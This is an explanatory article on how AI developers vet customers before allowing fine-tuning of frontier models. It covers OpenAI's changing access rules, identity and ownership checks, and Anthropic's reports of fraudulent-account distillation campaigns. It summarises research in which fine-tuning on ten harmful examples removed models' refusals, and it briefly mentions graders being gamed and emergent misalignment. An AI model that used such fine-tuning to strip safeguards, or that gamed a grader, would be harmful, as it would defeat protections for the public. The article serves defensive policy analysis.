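# Customer vetting as a condition for fine-tuning frontier AI models

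## What hosted fine-tuning is and why developers restrict it

Customer vetting means checking who a customer is and what they want before granting access to an AI model, or repeating such checks as a condition of continued access. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose models and sell access to them over the internet. Most customers use a model as it comes, but some developers also let customers train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. For certain models, these developers have offered fine-tuning only to customers who passed a check, ranging from proof of identity to a review of the planned product. The checks matter most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

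A developer can let customers use a powerful model without letting them retrain it, and vice versa. Retraining raises its own problem because it changes the weights, and the model's good behaviour depends on them.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on numbers inside the function called weights. Even a small model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

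Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds the model a passage, measures how probable the model considered the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. Developers first do this with enormous quantities of text, which gives the model its fluency and knowledge, including knowledge the developer would rather not share. They then train it to follow instructions, be useful, and refuse certain requests, such as a request to write malware. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate rulebook, so any later training that changes the weights can also change what the model refuses.

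Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's examples or reward signal. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer supplies data but never receives the weights. The provider can vet customers because they have to come to it for every job. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded a model such as Meta's Llama can retrain it without asking.

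### A job from upload to deployment

In OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer first prepares a file of examples, one per line. The minimum is ten, but OpenAI recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and training method, and starts the job. OpenAI's servers then run through the file, usually several times, adjusting the model's weights. This takes minutes or hours; in the guide's sample job, ten passes over a small file took about fifteen minutes. OpenAI screens the data and tests the finished model, and if the model passes, the customer receives an identifier for it. The customer can then use the new version in a product by replacing the standard model's name with that identifier.

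Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that rents out models from several developers. When a customer fine-tunes one, AWS trains a separate copy of the base model and gives only that customer access to it, so other customers' models don't change. End users interact with the tuned copy through the customer's product, usually without any contract with the company that built the original.

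OpenAI's guides list several training methods. Besides supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning there is direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with the answers the customer wants. In OpenAI's sample file a user asks what the weather is in San Francisco, and the paired answer is a correctly filled-in request to a weather service, with the city in the right slot. Nine more lines do the same for other cities. Trained on them, the model should turn any weather question into a request of that form. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of such a job as

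minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ is the original weights, and Δθ is the change the job makes to them. For each example i, uᵢ is the user's message, sᵢ is the standing instructions that come before it, and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. Each term in the sum shrinks as the model gives the wanted answer a higher probability. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or safe, or for preserving what the model did before.

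Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The customer writes or chooses a grader, which can be a rule, a program or another model. For each prompt, the system samples several answers from the model, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* explains that a supervised training example ends with the model's reply, while a reinforcement example ends with a reference answer for the grader to use.

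OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a fictional company that wants a model to answer security questionnaires from the company's own policy document, with questions such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model must return a label (yes, no, or needs review) and a short explanation. Half the score depends on whether the label matches the reference, and the other half depends on a second model's rating of the explanation from 0 to 1. An answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.75 earns 0.875. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to score well without answering correctly, and that the method cannot work if the model never succeeds at the task to begin with. The method suits difficult tasks with checkable answers, and the customer largely defines what counts as a good answer.

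### Why retraining differs from prompting

A customer can also steer a model by prompting, which means writing instructions into the conversation. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so its safety training stays in place and the instructions have no effect on a new conversation unless they are included again. People do find wordings that get past refusals, but they have to use the wording each time, and the developer can train the next version to resist it.

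Fine-tuning can change what the model refuses, and the change holds in every later conversation with that copy, whoever is using it. Qi and colleagues found that one set of standing instructions failed to break the refusals of two models before fine-tuning, but mostly worked after the models were trained on ten examples.

That result was one of several in an October 2023 study that still shapes how developers think about hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI had recently opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it later scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, so the figures don't describe any model now at the frontier. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer for harmfulness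 from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked its ratings against those of human raters. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5, before and after tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
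| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.)

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on. They did not overlap with the 330 test requests, so the model had lost its general tendency to refuse rather than just memorised a few bad answers. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same work, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) interpret this as the removal of a restraint rather than the addition of a new behaviour. The harmless datasets did much less damage, and most of the test requests still did not produce the worst kind of answer. That finding is more awkward, though, because an honest customer might upload the same sort of data.

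Later work has confirmed the accidental effect on small downloadable models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics problems still weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. The evidence for hosted models is less clear. A trial on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) suggested that OpenAI had by then built safeguards into its service. The researchers drew few conclusions from it because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains the model or what else it does to the model.

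Henderson and colleagues drew the wider conclusion from the 2023 numbers that a closed model customers can fine-tune carries much the same risk as an open one. That fairly describes how easily fine-tuning removed refusals, but it understates the control a provider keeps by holding the weights. The provider can refuse a customer, inspect the training data, test the tuned copy, switch it off and decline the next job. The case for vetting rests on this difference between closed and open models. Henderson and colleagues themselves allow in the brief that closed models may prove easier to protect, with some loss of customer privacy.

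### Where the harm comes from

A tuned model can do damage through four routes, and a check that blocks one may do nothing about another.

The most obvious risk is a customer who signs up to remove the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found that an attacker could do this by choosing only the training data, while the provider ran its own training procedure. A job costs twenty cents, too little to deter anyone, so developers look to customers' identity and stated purpose instead.

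A customer's purpose can also change after approval. A firm may apply honestly to tune a model for customer support, pass every check, and a year later have new owners or a new product that the original approval didn't consider. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that developers commit in advance to reviewing access decisions as uses and technology change, and that they set out the conditions for both granting and withdrawing access. Their proposal covers every kind of access, including fine-tuning.

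Vetting can also fail when the checks were sound, if someone who never went through them takes over the account. In OpenAI's guide, the commands that upload data and start a job identify the customer by an API key, a long password that software sends with each request. Anyone who steals a key with the right permissions gets the customer's approved access, including to any models the customer has already tuned. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in September 2026 the company let administrators set expiry dates on keys and restrict who can create them. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key is useful, but OpenAI introduced both measures as general account controls and did not mention fine-tuning.

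Finally, a well-meaning customer can damage the model by accident. Henderson and colleagues describe someone who tunes a model for a school app without realising that the process also weakened its safety training. Children then use a model that the app's maker believes is as careful as the original. An identity check would not catch this, because the customer has been honest about who it is and what it wants. The brief recommends that providers warn customers that the base model's protections may not survive tuning. A warning is easy to give, but it only helps customers who can test for the problem. The damage can be hard to spot because training on a narrow task sometimes alters behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment.

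### The range of access conditions

Developers have answered these risks with conditions of very different strictness, and the same company may apply several at once.

Open sign-up is the loosest arrangement. McKay, in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, reported in 2025 that any paying customer could apply supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, so in effect the only vetting was a payment card. On the same day, OpenAI set a stricter condition for a stronger product, reinforcement fine-tuning of the reasoning model o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, it was open only to "verified organizations", so customers first had to complete an identity check.

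Use-case review goes further by examining what the customer wants the access for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a procedure in which the developer first writes a policy on which uses justify access to a model with dual-use capabilities, meaning those useful to both defenders and attackers. The developer then collects information on whether a customer's intended use fits the policy, and separately confirms the customer's identity and trustworthiness, for instance with a government-issued document. The procedure covers access in general, and restricting fine-tuning is one of several measures. The clearest working examples in 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders and its Rosalind programme for life-science research, both require approval and give customers a finished model to use, not to retrain.

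Under an invitation system, the developer or cloud platform picks its customers. OpenAI ran reinforcement fine-tuning as an alpha programme for several months before opening it to verified organisations. Similarly, in early 2024 a team of AWS experts worked with customers to tune Anthropic's Claude models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that the service was generally available that November, but only for the most compact Claude model.

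The strictest restriction is to stop offering fine-tuning, and OpenAI has been moving towards that. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which it scheduled for 23 October 2026 in the case of o4-mini. The service had already fallen well behind the frontier. OpenAI lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, and no GPT-5 or GPT-6 models. A company that wants to retrain GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cannot do so on the self-serve platform, even if it can prove its identity and purpose.

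## How developers have offered fine-tuning on their own platforms

Changes in access conditions are easiest to trace on OpenAI's platform, because the company sold fine-tuning directly to customers and published dates for most of the changes. Anthropic and Google have relied more on cloud platforms. According to Tessl, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, Claude can be fine-tuned on Amazon Bedrock and Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

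### Self-service tuning, 2023 to 2025

On 22 August 2023, OpenAI announced a new fine-tuning service that covered GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its existing service, which let customers tune some older models, closed on 4 January 2024. Models tuned on the old service stopped working, and OpenAI told their owners to train replacements on the new one. OpenAI later said thousands of organisations had used the new service. Customers could upload a file and start a job without anyone at OpenAI approving the project. Qi and colleagues used this service to remove a model's refusals with ten examples.

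GPT-4 was a much stronger model, and in 2023 OpenAI allowed customers to tune it only through experimental access. OpenAI's 2026 retirement schedule lists tuned versions of GPT-4 separately, so some customers did get access. At first, then, OpenAI opened the weaker model to tuning and restricted the stronger one, as a cautious developer might be expected to do.

That arrangement did not last. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024 and launched fine-tuning for it five days later. On 6 August it released a new version of GPT-4o, then its flagship, and two weeks later it announced that all API users, meaning every customer whose software connects to OpenAI's models, could fine-tune that version. For about three weeks, until the release of o1-preview on 12 September, ordinary customers could fine-tune the strongest general model OpenAI sold. Less than a year after Qi and colleagues published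 their attack, the company had apparently decided that it did not need to hand-pick customers for this.

On 1 October 2024, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o on images as well as text. On the same day it launched a platform for distillation, in which a customer collects answers from a large model and trains a smaller one on them. Distillation makes the gap between tunable models and the frontier harder to measure, because a small model that customers are allowed to fine-tune can gain some of the skill of a large model that is closed to fine-tuning.

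OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and opened it and its mini version to supervised fine-tuning the same day. GPT-4.1 was the last general-purpose model the company opened in this way. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4.5 that February as its largest chat model, but the company's changelog never listed it as available for fine-tuning.

### Tighter conditions for reasoning models

The o1 models were a new type, called reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning for reasoning models as an alpha programme, an early trial for selected organisations, rather than opening them to tuning as it had GPT-4o. One participant, Accordance, used the programme for tax and accounting work, and OpenAI reported a 40% increase in the model's performance. That figure comes from the launch announcement, so it is better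 read as advertising than as a test result.

OpenAI made the method generally available to verified organisations on 7 May 2025. They could tune o4-mini, a small reasoning model released three weeks earlier, but not o3, the larger model released alongside it. OpenAI also offered half-price training to customers who shared their datasets, which the company could use to improve later models. Access did not depend on sharing data. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the method as suited to specialised fields such as law, finance and security.

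Access to fine-tuning was much narrower for the next model, GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 with no public option. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was in private beta and that the company was working with "dozens of customers" to refine it before a wider release. Microsoft likewise lists GPT-5 tuning on Azure as a private preview.

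The beta added two features that matter for vetting. Customers could train the model to call tools, and they could write their own criteria for scoring it. Two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team explained this style of training in a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organizer for software developers. Their examples came from two makers of coding agents, Cognition and Cosine. During training, the model calls tools the customer has put on the internet, and the customer's own program scores the whole attempt. Each attempt by Cognition's agent, Devin, ran in its own isolated virtual machine.

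In an ordinary supervised job, a provider can read the customer's file before training starts. When the model learns from live tools and a customer's scoring program, a check of uploaded data will miss some of what shapes the model, because much of it is on the customer's side. Knowing and trusting the customer therefore matters more here. OpenAI's stated reason for keeping the group small, however, was to refine the product.

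The wider release of GPT-5 fine-tuning never happened. OpenAI's changelog runs to 5 November 2026, but its last fine-tuning entry, which adds preference training for the GPT-4.1 models, is from 4 June 2025. OpenAI later released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but customers outside the beta were still tuning models released in April 2025.

### The wind-down

On 7 May 2026, thirteen days after GPT-5.5 reached the API, OpenAI told developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users that day and to inactive customers on 2 July. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's notice still listed this schedule in mid-November 2026.

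Both cut-offs depend on a customer's past activity and do not involve checking who the customer is or why it wants to fine-tune a model. A company that had weakened a model's refusals without failing OpenAI's tests, and was still using the result, would have kept its access, but a hospital planning its first project in June 2026 would have had none, however good its credentials. The cut-offs reduce the number of people who can misuse the service, but they do not select for safer customers.

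OpenAI's stated reason was that customers no longer needed the service. Tessl quotes its email to developers, which said newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) reports the same explanation, that prompting now does most of what fine-tuning used to do, faster and more cheaply. The blog also gives its own reason for giving up tuned models, comparing one to a private copy of somebody else's software, which is easy to make but hard to maintain because the owner must redo the work for every new base model.

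OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure, and the public notice contains only dates. Outside developers on OpenAI's forum guessed at the reason. One, in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing hardware.

OpenAI's explanation fits customers who tuned a model mainly to get a consistent format or tone. It fits less well with OpenAI's plans seven months earlier, when it was extending GPT-5 tuning to harder tasks and expected a wider release. Some demand also remained elsewhere. In a post aimed at OpenAI's customers, Microsoft reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It promoted Azure as the only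 place to tune those two models from April 2026. Microsoft was selling the alternative, so its post shows that a market existed but not how large it was on OpenAI's platform.

### What happens to models already tuned

In May 2026 OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep running until it deprecated their base models. The word "deprecated" caused confusion because, as Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI then defined a model as deprecated from the day it announced the model's retirement. By that definition, tuned copies of o4-mini should have stopped running in April 2026, before OpenAI made the promise. But they ran until 23 October 2026, when OpenAI removed them along with tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models.

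On 14 October it also announced that the remaining models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, will leave the API on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. Customers can still start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January, so a model trained at the last moment will be available for about a week.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. One developer in the May forum thread had counted on that for the GPT-4.1 series, but the company gave three months. Its policy allows a faster schedule where safety or compliance requires it, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter schedule, so the short notice is not evidence of a safety problem.

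Earlier model retirements were easier on customers. When OpenAI announced the end of two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions in November 2023, it let customers keep using models already fine-tuned from them. When it stopped new fine-tuning on two older models in October 2024, it recommended GPT-4o mini, which customers could fine-tune. For the models removed in October 2026, it recommended standard models that customers cannot fine-tune on its public service. A company that depended on a fine-tuned model now has to rely on prompting a standard model, or move its data to another provider and train again.

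In some cases, OpenAI customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging with the sales team to buy dedicated capacity. OpenAI does not say whether this includes tuned models. Even if it does, the customer would only be keeping an old model, and the price would probably be too high for small organisations.

OpenAI also lists no public route to fine-tuning GPT-5 or a later model. It will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, and under its notice any fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule. This includes models built in the private beta, unless their owners have negotiated other terms. A large customer may still be able to arrange a custom model with OpenAI.

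For most customers, OpenAI now does the specialised training itself and checks who may use the result. The Daybreak Red tier gives separately approved customers access to models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind for approved life-science organisations a week before it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. In both cases, approval lets customers use the models but not retrain them.

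### Whether stricter checks followed stronger models

The table sets each offer beside the strongest model OpenAI was selling at the time, going by the company's own descriptions.

| Date | What customers could tune | Condition | OpenAI's strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Self-service | GPT-4 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Experimental access | GPT-4 |
| 20 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Open to all API users | GPT-4o |
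| December 2024 | Reasoning models, by reinforcement | Alpha programme for selected organisations | o1 |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Self-service | o1-pro |
| 7 May 2025 | o4-mini, by reinforcement | Verified organisations | o3 |
| 7 May 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano | Any paying customer | o3 |
| 6 October 2025 | GPT-5, by reinforcement | Private beta with dozens of customers | GPT-5 Pro |
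| 7 May 2026 | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Must have run a fine-tuning job before | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 2 July 2026 | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Must also have used a tuned model in the past 60 days | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Same as July | GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 January 2027 | No models | Closed to everyone | Not yet known |

When OpenAI offered fine-tuning for two models on different terms at the same time, it usually set stricter conditions for the stronger one. Fine-tuning access was harder to get for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1 nano on the day both became tunable. The conditions on its newest reasoning models from late 2024 also fit this pattern, as OpenAI required an identity check for o4-mini and limited GPT-5 to a hand-picked group.

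Over the whole period, capability and access restrictions are much less closely related. GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet OpenAI opened fine-tuning of both to ordinary customers. If OpenAI had set conditions by capability alone, GPT-4o should have been at least as restricted as GPT-4 was in 2023. The company may have become more confident in its automatic checks by then, or it may simply have finished developing the product, and the dates fit either explanation.

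The pattern is harder to interpret because all the reasoning models with special conditions used reinforcement fine-tuning, while the models open to ordinary customers used supervised or preference training. OpenAI never offered public supervised tuning of GPT-5, or reinforcement tuning of a weak model without a check. The restrictions might therefore reflect the strength of the models or the difficulty of running a new and complicated service. The identity check on o4-mini is the best evidence that OpenAI had reasons beyond product testing, because it kept the check when the service left its trial stage.

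The delay before customers could tune a new model also grew, though not steadily. It was two weeks for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and there was none for GPT-4.1. After that, OpenAI opened no newer general-purpose model to public fine-tuning. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best models customers could tune were almost seventeen months old, so an identity check on the service would have protected only older models.

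## Checking who the customer is

From May 2025, organisations had to prove their identity to OpenAI before they could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. This is the clearest case of a developer requiring an identity check before a customer can retrain a model. OpenAI had announced the check a month earlier for access to some of its future models, and most of the identity checks that it and Anthropic have added since also apply to using models rather than retraining them. The steps are much the same, so the checks on use are good evidence of whether a developer can establish who a customer is, but weaker evidence of how much misuse of fine-tuning an identity check prevents.

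*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI sells access. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could verify about four a year. OpenAI warned that not every organisation would qualify. It has since tightened the rules. According to its *API Organization Verification* page, as of November 2026, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and some products also require a separate check on the business.

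### The document and the face

OpenAI first asks applicants for an official identity document. It accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits, among others, as long as the document is the original, in date and undamaged. It rejects photocopies, scans, screenshots and digital licences. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets almost the same terms. If the check works, the developer learns that a government has issued an identity in the name shown and that the document looks genuine, but not who is holding it.

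The checker compares a live selfie of the applicant with the portrait on the document to confirm that they show the same person. OpenAI lists a mismatch among the common reasons for failure. Both companies say only that they may ask for a selfie, so some applicants may get through on the document alone. A successful match links a living person to an account on the day of the check, but that person may be acting for somebody else, and the check doesn't show what they plan to do with the model.

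OpenAI checks the identity and background of its subcontractors' staff separately. Staff must meet Identity Assurance Level 3, the highest of three levels in the US government's identity standard. They must also undergo background screening, which includes a search of criminal records for the previous seven years and, where the law allows, checks of employment and education. OpenAI's list of what customers must supply includes nothing comparable to this screening. That is understandable for a service with a very large number of customers, but it means that verification covers a customer's name and papers and reveals little about their past.

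Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, collects the documents for Anthropic and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can look at them when needed, for instance to decide an appeal. TechRadar reported that the arrangement worried some users. Anthropic first described only checks on individuals and later added checks on businesses. It says it is introducing both "for a few use cases" and people may have to complete them when they try to use certain capabilities, which it does not name. It does not mention fine-tuning, so its checks are evidence about vetting for the use of models rather than for fine-tuning them.

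### The company and its owners

Checking an employee's passport does not verify the employer. The company may not exist, the employee may have no authority to act for it, or its owners may be people the AI developer would refuse to serve. When OpenAI announced its 2025 identity check, Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected that individual developers would have to prove their affiliation as well as their identity. It thought that tying each of them to one client organisation would help OpenAI vet the organisations.

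OpenAI's business check now covers some of this gap. The applicant gives the organisation's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may also ask for business documents and evidence that the applicant is allowed to complete the process, and it may compare the answers with company registers or tax records. Anthropic asks an organisation's representative for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for their own ID. A match shows that the company is on a register but not that it does any real business, and a newly registered company can pass as easily as an old one.

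OpenAI does more to check businesses that want its cyber models. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of banks' customer checks. Persona contacts the person named on the application and runs the check, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible and suitable. The person who signs the application form must also confirm that they have the authority to do so and promise to report any change in the answers. The form relies on the applicant's honesty, though a false answer is a breach of contract and lets OpenAI end access.

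A company's ownership is harder to check than its place of registration. Anthropic had long barred customers in China and certain other places, but companies from those places kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reported that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore served this purpose. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from barred regions, wherever they operate, including any organisation that such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50% of.

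The word "indirectly" is ambiguous. Suppose a firm in China owns 60% of a company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a company in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese firm 36% of the German company, which is under the limit. If the test is who holds the majority at each level, the German company is over the limit, because the Chinese firm controls the Singapore company and through it the German one. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, although the wider ban on control would probably cover this case. Finding out who owns a customer is a bigger problem. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of what an organisation must supply mentions shareholders, so a developer that wants this information has to ask separately or investigate.

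Sanctions checks are much easier to automate. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI uses Persona to check new users against more than 100 international sanctions and warning lists, and that it can follow up with further verification or a manual review. This catches names that a government has already listed, but not new companies or unlisted people who act for listed ones.

### Protecting the account after approval

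Customers keep their access for months after a single identity check. OpenAI has addressed this most thoroughly in Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, which governs use but not fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company checks the customer as well as the request because a request to find vulnerabilities in code reads the same whether the user plans to repair the code or attack it. Applicants therefore submit a government ID through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Passing does not guarantee approval, since OpenAI says the decision also depends on the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for the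 lower tier, Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for approved organisations. OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations in the programme.

The rules on signing in came later. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a mode that replaces passwords with passkeys, cryptographic credentials held on a device. The mode also turns off account recovery by email or text message, since someone who controls a customer's inbox could otherwise take over the account. OpenAI first told individual members using its most capable cyber models to adopt this mode by 1 June 2026. It later required at least one passkey on a physical security key. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not meet this requirement, because its owner may be able to copy it to another device. OpenAI also moved the deadline to 1 September, then to 1 October for existing members.

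OpenAI also requires individuals to set up a qualifying key before the ID check can begin. Members who later switch this protection off can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply. The physical key gives OpenAI good reason to think that the person signing in holds the same device as the person it approved. It does not stop an approved person from misusing the access or lending out the key.

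OpenAI checks organisations differently. It initially let them attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing, and it requires Daybreak Red customers to use single sign-on, in which the employer controls every employee's login. For GPT-6 Cyber, it normally accepts requests from a customer's software only from approved internet addresses. This last rule would suit a fine-tuning service best, because it could stop a thief from using a stolen API key.

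### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest recorded failure of customer checks at a frontier developer involved using a model rather than fine-tuning one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with that of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

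A second accusation followed in June. Eastland's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, describes a letter in which Anthropic told US senators and White House officials about a bigger campaign. The table gives Anthropic's figures for both campaigns.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
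| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Technical data sent with requests, traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | The same kind of data, matched to public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Technical data, with timing that matched the company's product plans |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Not reported |

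These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic also used the February case to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. TechInformed found that none of the three companies accused in February had responded, and Alibaba declined to comment on the later letter. Anthropic says it named the three with high confidence and that other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity, but outsiders cannot check the underlying data.

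Even if every figure is right, the case does not show that anyone defeated a check that required a passport and a live selfie. Anthropic does not say what the holders of the 24,000 accounts had to prove when they signed up. It does say that people most often set up such accounts by exploiting its offers for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for those offers, which were meant to make access easier for sympathetic groups.

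The Alibaba campaign began after that change. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates it from 22 April to 5 June 2026, about two months after the February announcement. The stronger verification may have closed the particular routes that Anthropic named, but it did not prevent a campaign with a similar number of accounts and more traffic. The 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts and 45 days average about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so most of these accounts may not have looked suspicious on volume alone. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns by the pattern across many accounts, which a check on one applicant cannot reveal.

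A developer's own checks can also fail. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification for Daybreak Blue, withdrew access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again. It has not said how many accounts were involved or whether anyone misused one. This programme too covered use rather than fine-tuning, but the incident shows why developers need to be able to withdraw approval.

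### What a beaten check is still worth

Even an imperfect check makes abuse harder, though how much harder depends greatly on the kind of abuse. If every account needed its own verified person, as OpenAI's current verification rule requires, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people with valid documents. Under the 2025 rule, 5,000 people could have verified that many accounts over a year. Either requirement would seriously burden a business that depends on replacing banned accounts quickly.

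Removing a model's refusals takes only one account. Someone repeating the attack by Qi and colleagues on a service with an identity check could show their own passport. The Anthropic figures are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning. An identity rule might barely slow down a determined individual with a harmful dataset, even if it would badly hamper mass copying, and the provider would have to rely on its checks of the data and the tuned model.

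Identity checks also help a developer trace misuse. Anthropic traced some accounts to named companies and even individual researchers without having their passports, but it did so by comparing technical data across many accounts. One person running one small fine-tuning job would leave much less to compare, so a verified name may be the provider's best lead. A name also gives the provider someone to hold to a contract. Under the Daybreak terms, a business must cover OpenAI's costs, without a cap, if a third party claims damages over a breach of those terms. Such terms should worry an established company with assets to lose, but they will matter much less to a shell company or to a customer in a country where OpenAI would struggle to enforce them.

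Verification helps most with keeping banned customers out. If a ban applies only to an account, the customer can return with a new email address. A provider that has verified the person and the business can refuse the same passport or registration number next time, and OpenAI warns that attempting more than one verification may lead to blocked access. A company can still send a different employee or set up another subsidiary, so the ownership check matters even though it is the least developed step. A ban also does more damage to customers who fine-tune, because they lose the tuned model along with the account, whereas a company that has collected 13 million exchanges keeps them.

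## Reviewing what the customer wants the model for

A customer can prove its identity and still want a model for a purpose the provider would reject. In a use-case review, applicants usually describe the product they plan to build or the work their team does, and the provider decides whether to accept it. Microsoft's rules for Azure are a useful case study because the company has published them since 2023 and had changed them a great deal by 2026.

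### Registering each use on Azure

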